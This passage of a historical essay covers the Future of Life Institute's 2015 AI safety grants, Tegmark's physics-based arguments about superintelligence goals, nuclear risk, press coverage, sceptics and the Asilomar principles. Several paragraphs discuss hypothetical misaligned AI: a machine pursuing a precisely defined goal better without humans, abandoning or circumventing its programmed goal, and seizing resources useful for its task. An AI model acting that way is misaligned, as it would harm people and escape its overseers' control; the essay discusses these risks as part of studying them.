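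This is a modest and sensible use of physics, because the claim is only that simple models can help before a technology exists. But Tsiolkovsky could rely on the conservation of momentum, which physicists had understood for more than two centuries. Nobody has found an equally reliable law for the behaviour of AI systems, so the institute had to guess which simplifications would preserve the important parts of the problem.

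Open Philanthropy, the foundation where Karnofsky worked, contributed $1,186,000 because it saw more good proposals than Musk's money would cover. Musk had capped his share of this round at $6 million and required the institute to spend it evenly over three years. The foundation was pleased with the proposals chosen but noticed that they included rather little on deep learning, the now-dominant method of training large neural networks. Reviewers favoured proposals under $100,000, and some strong applicants from leading institutions withdrew. The foundation thought the small budgets might have put some applicants off.

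In hindsight this was a serious gap. One of the smaller grants, $50,000, went to Paul Christiano for work on how a system could act as a human overseer would want. Christiano later helped create reinforcement learning from human feedback, which, as Ough notes, every major language model now relies on. The grant was too small and the path too indirect to credit Musk's programme with that result, but the case suggests that the size of a grant was a poor guide to which work would matter.

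### What goal could a physicist write down?

Tegmark made his most distinctive use of physics in a short paper, *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2014), where he asked what it would mean to give a superintelligence a final goal. The goal in chess is clear, but a goal for the whole future of the universe would have to apply to any arrangement of matter that the machine might bring about. He wrote that, leaving quantum effects aside, a fully defined goal would specify where every particle should be at the end of time, though it isn't clear that time has an end.

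He then looked for goals that physics could define exactly. One is entropy, and a machine that maximised it would bring about heat death. Others include the fraction of matter that belongs to some organism, such as humans or *E. coli*, the amount of computation that the universe can perform, and the amount of consciousness, if a mathematical theory of consciousness turns out to be right. Maximising consciousness sounds better than the rest, but Tegmark doubted that 10 billion people in unbearable pain are better than 9 billion happy ones. He could find no goal that was both definable and desirable. Humans are a historical accident and not the best solution to any physics problem, so a machine with an exactly defined goal could probably achieve it better without us.

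Tegmark also questioned whether a machine would keep its goal as it learned more. In his example, people tell a machine to maximise the number of human souls that reach heaven. At first it encourages compassion and churchgoing, but then it finds out that there are no souls, so its goal no longer refers to anything. The goal "maximise the meaningfulness of human life" might fail in the same way.

This is a real difficulty, and other researchers were working on it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's grant covered a version it called "ontology identification", the problem of how a machine can find the things its goal was about if people defined the goal using one picture of the world and the machine later develops a better one.

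Tegmark's demand for a definition in terms of particles goes too far, however. He worried that the machine would need to assign a value to more than a googolplex of possible arrangements, but a simple rule can assign values to a huge number of arrangements. A panel of 300 switches has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible settings, more than there are atoms in the observable universe, and counting the switches that are on gives each setting a value. The hard part is finding a rule that captures what people care about. Doctors aim at health without defining it in terms of particles, and they can ask a patient when a case is unclear. Several of the 2015 grants funded similar approaches, in which a machine would learn what people prefer by observing them.

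Tegmark's other example is about evolution. Evolution favors genes that get copied, yet people who understand this still use contraceptives. He feared that a machine might likewise come to see its programmed goal as banal and find ways around it. But by his own account, people never had the goal of spreading their genes. Evolution gave them a desire for sex and a taste for sweet food, which used to help them reproduce, and people who use contraceptives are still following those desires. So the example is poor evidence that a machine would abandon its goal. It is much better evidence of a different danger, that training a machine for one goal can produce a machine that has another.

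### Humanity's report card

In early 2015 Tegmark applied the cosmic perspective to nuclear weapons in a talk at the New York Academy of Medicine. He described the world's arsenal as a machine with two knobs, one for its explosive power and one for the probability that it goes off in a given year. In *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective*, Tegmark (2015) graded humanity's management of such risks. He wrote that an ordinary teacher might give us a B minus since we are still alive, but that as a cosmologist he could give no more than a D, because life could flourish for billions of years and we have "10⁵⁷ times more volume at our disposal".

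He didn't show how he got this number, but it is about right for the Earth's volume compared with the region that Armstrong and Sandberg's fusion probes could reach. That region has a radius of 7.6 billion light years, which makes it about 1.4 × 10⁵⁷ times as big as the Earth. But almost all of it is empty space. At 50 billion stars per galaxy, it contains about 4 × 10¹⁹ stars, compared with one in our solar system. This ratio is smaller than the volume ratio by a factor of more than 10³⁷.

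Tegmark's argument depends more on the timescale than on the volume. If the risk of wiping ourselves out is 1% a year, we can expect to last about a century, and if it is one in ten thousand, about 10,000 years. For an even chance of surviving a billion years, the average risk would have to be below one in a billion per year. He called all the usual estimates "pathetic" by this standard.

He exaggerated the contrast, though, when he wrote that from the traditional point of view, destroying ourselves within a century "may not seem like such a big deal". Most people would care a great deal about the death of everyone they know, even if they had never thought about galaxies. He also moved quickly from nuclear war to the loss of the whole future, but a war would cause that loss only if it killed everyone or permanently prevented recovery.

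Neither his practical advice nor his warning about AI depends on cosmology. He argued that no country needs more than 200 nuclear weapons, because 200 are enough to deter an attacker and more would only increase the danger of a nuclear winter. His warning about AI drew on the case of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 received an alarm that American missiles were on their way and, against protocol, did not pass it on. A computer that reliably followed protocol would have passed it on. This is a good reason to keep people involved in decisions about launching missiles, and it applies even to quite simple machines.

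Tegmark returned to both subjects in his book *Life 3.0* (2017). In one chapter, he describes what life might achieve within the laws of physics over the next billion years and beyond. A spinning black hole, for example, could in principle release up to 29% of its mass as energy, far more than fusion does. He also discusses settling other galaxies before dark energy puts them out of reach, and how a central power might keep control of colonies whose replies take billions of years to arrive. In another chapter, he repeats his question about final goals.

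Tegmark thinks we are probably the only advanced civilisation in the observable universe, unlike most writers who cite the lack of alien signals as a reason to fear for the future. He concludes that if we destroy ourselves, nobody else will take our place. That would make our destruction worse for anyone who values a universe with minds in it, but it doesn't affect the probability that AI causes it. The early chapters of the book, which deal with jobs, weapons and laws, depend little on cosmology.

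### Headlines and sceptics

The press also showed little interest in physics and wrote mostly about famous men and robots. Wired's *Artificial Intelligence Has Arrived, and That Really Worries the World's Brightest Minds* (2015) opened with Musk on stage in Puerto Rico and mentioned Hawking in the next sentence. The Christian Science Monitor covered Musk's gift that January in *Elon Musk spends $10 million to stop robot uprising* (2015), and the Oxford Martin School covered the July grants in *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*. Readers would hardly have guessed that the money would fund projects on software verification and the ethics of planning algorithms. Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, quotes Tegmark's complaint that the danger of the *Terminator* scenario is that it "distracts from the real issues".

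Famous physicists got the subject into the news, but Hawking had no special knowledge of AI, and a reader could reasonably wonder why his opinion should count for more than anyone else's. Scientific American credited Tegmark's initiative with prompting the warnings from Hawking, Musk and Bill Gates. That gives Tegmark too much credit, because Musk and Gates had both praised Bostrom's book. Russell's was probably the most valuable signature on the 2014 article. He had co-written the standard textbook on AI, so nobody could dismiss him as a physicist commenting outside his field.

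AI researchers disagreed among themselves. Francesca Rossi, then president of one of the field's main international conferences, called the grant programme "much needed", and two past or present presidents of the leading AI association also welcomed it. All three had just received grants of $200,000 or more, so their praise is weak evidence of what their colleagues thought.

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, said in March 2015 that he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. He meant that it was too early to work on the problem. His argument assumes that the problem would develop slowly enough for people to deal with it when it came, as overcrowding on a new planet presumably would. Someone who expected an intelligence explosion could not assume that. AI has also advanced much faster since then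 than his comparison suggested. Most of the 2015 grants went to problems that existing systems already had, so his objection applied more to the news coverage than to the research.

Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory, objected on different grounds. He has argued that the urge to dominate comes from evolution, and that machines will not have it unless someone builds it in. This is a good reply to Hawking's reasoning from human history and to the picture of AI as an invading species. It is weaker against Omohundro's argument, in which a machine takes resources because they are useful for its task, without any urge to dominate. Despite this disagreement, Facebook's AI research leaders were among the signatories of the open letter, which called only for research and did not require belief in an intelligence explosion.

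The institute's second big conference took place in January 2017 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had met in 1975 to agree on precautions for genetic engineering. Participants voted on a set of principles and kept the 23 that at least 90% of them supported. Five concerned research, 13 ethics and values, and five the longer term. Under these principles, developers should avoid racing each other at the expense of safety, and any system able to improve itself rapidly should be subject to strict controls. You On AI's *Future of Life Institute* reports that more than a thousand researchers endorsed the principles.

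The principles contain no cosmology, though they come close in warning that advanced AI could be a profound change in the history of life on Earth. They were easy to sign because they set no deadlines and had no means of enforcement. The requirement of 90% agreement also excluded most disputed questions, which in 2017 included how dangerous AI was and whether anyone should slow it down.

Physicists later took up that argument more openly. Tegmark and Aguirre still lead the institute, which published an open letter in 2023 calling for a pause in AI development and a statement in 2025 calling for a conditional ban on superintelligence. In February 2026, Tegmark said that safety should not depend on a company's internal policy and called on lawmakers to set the limits.
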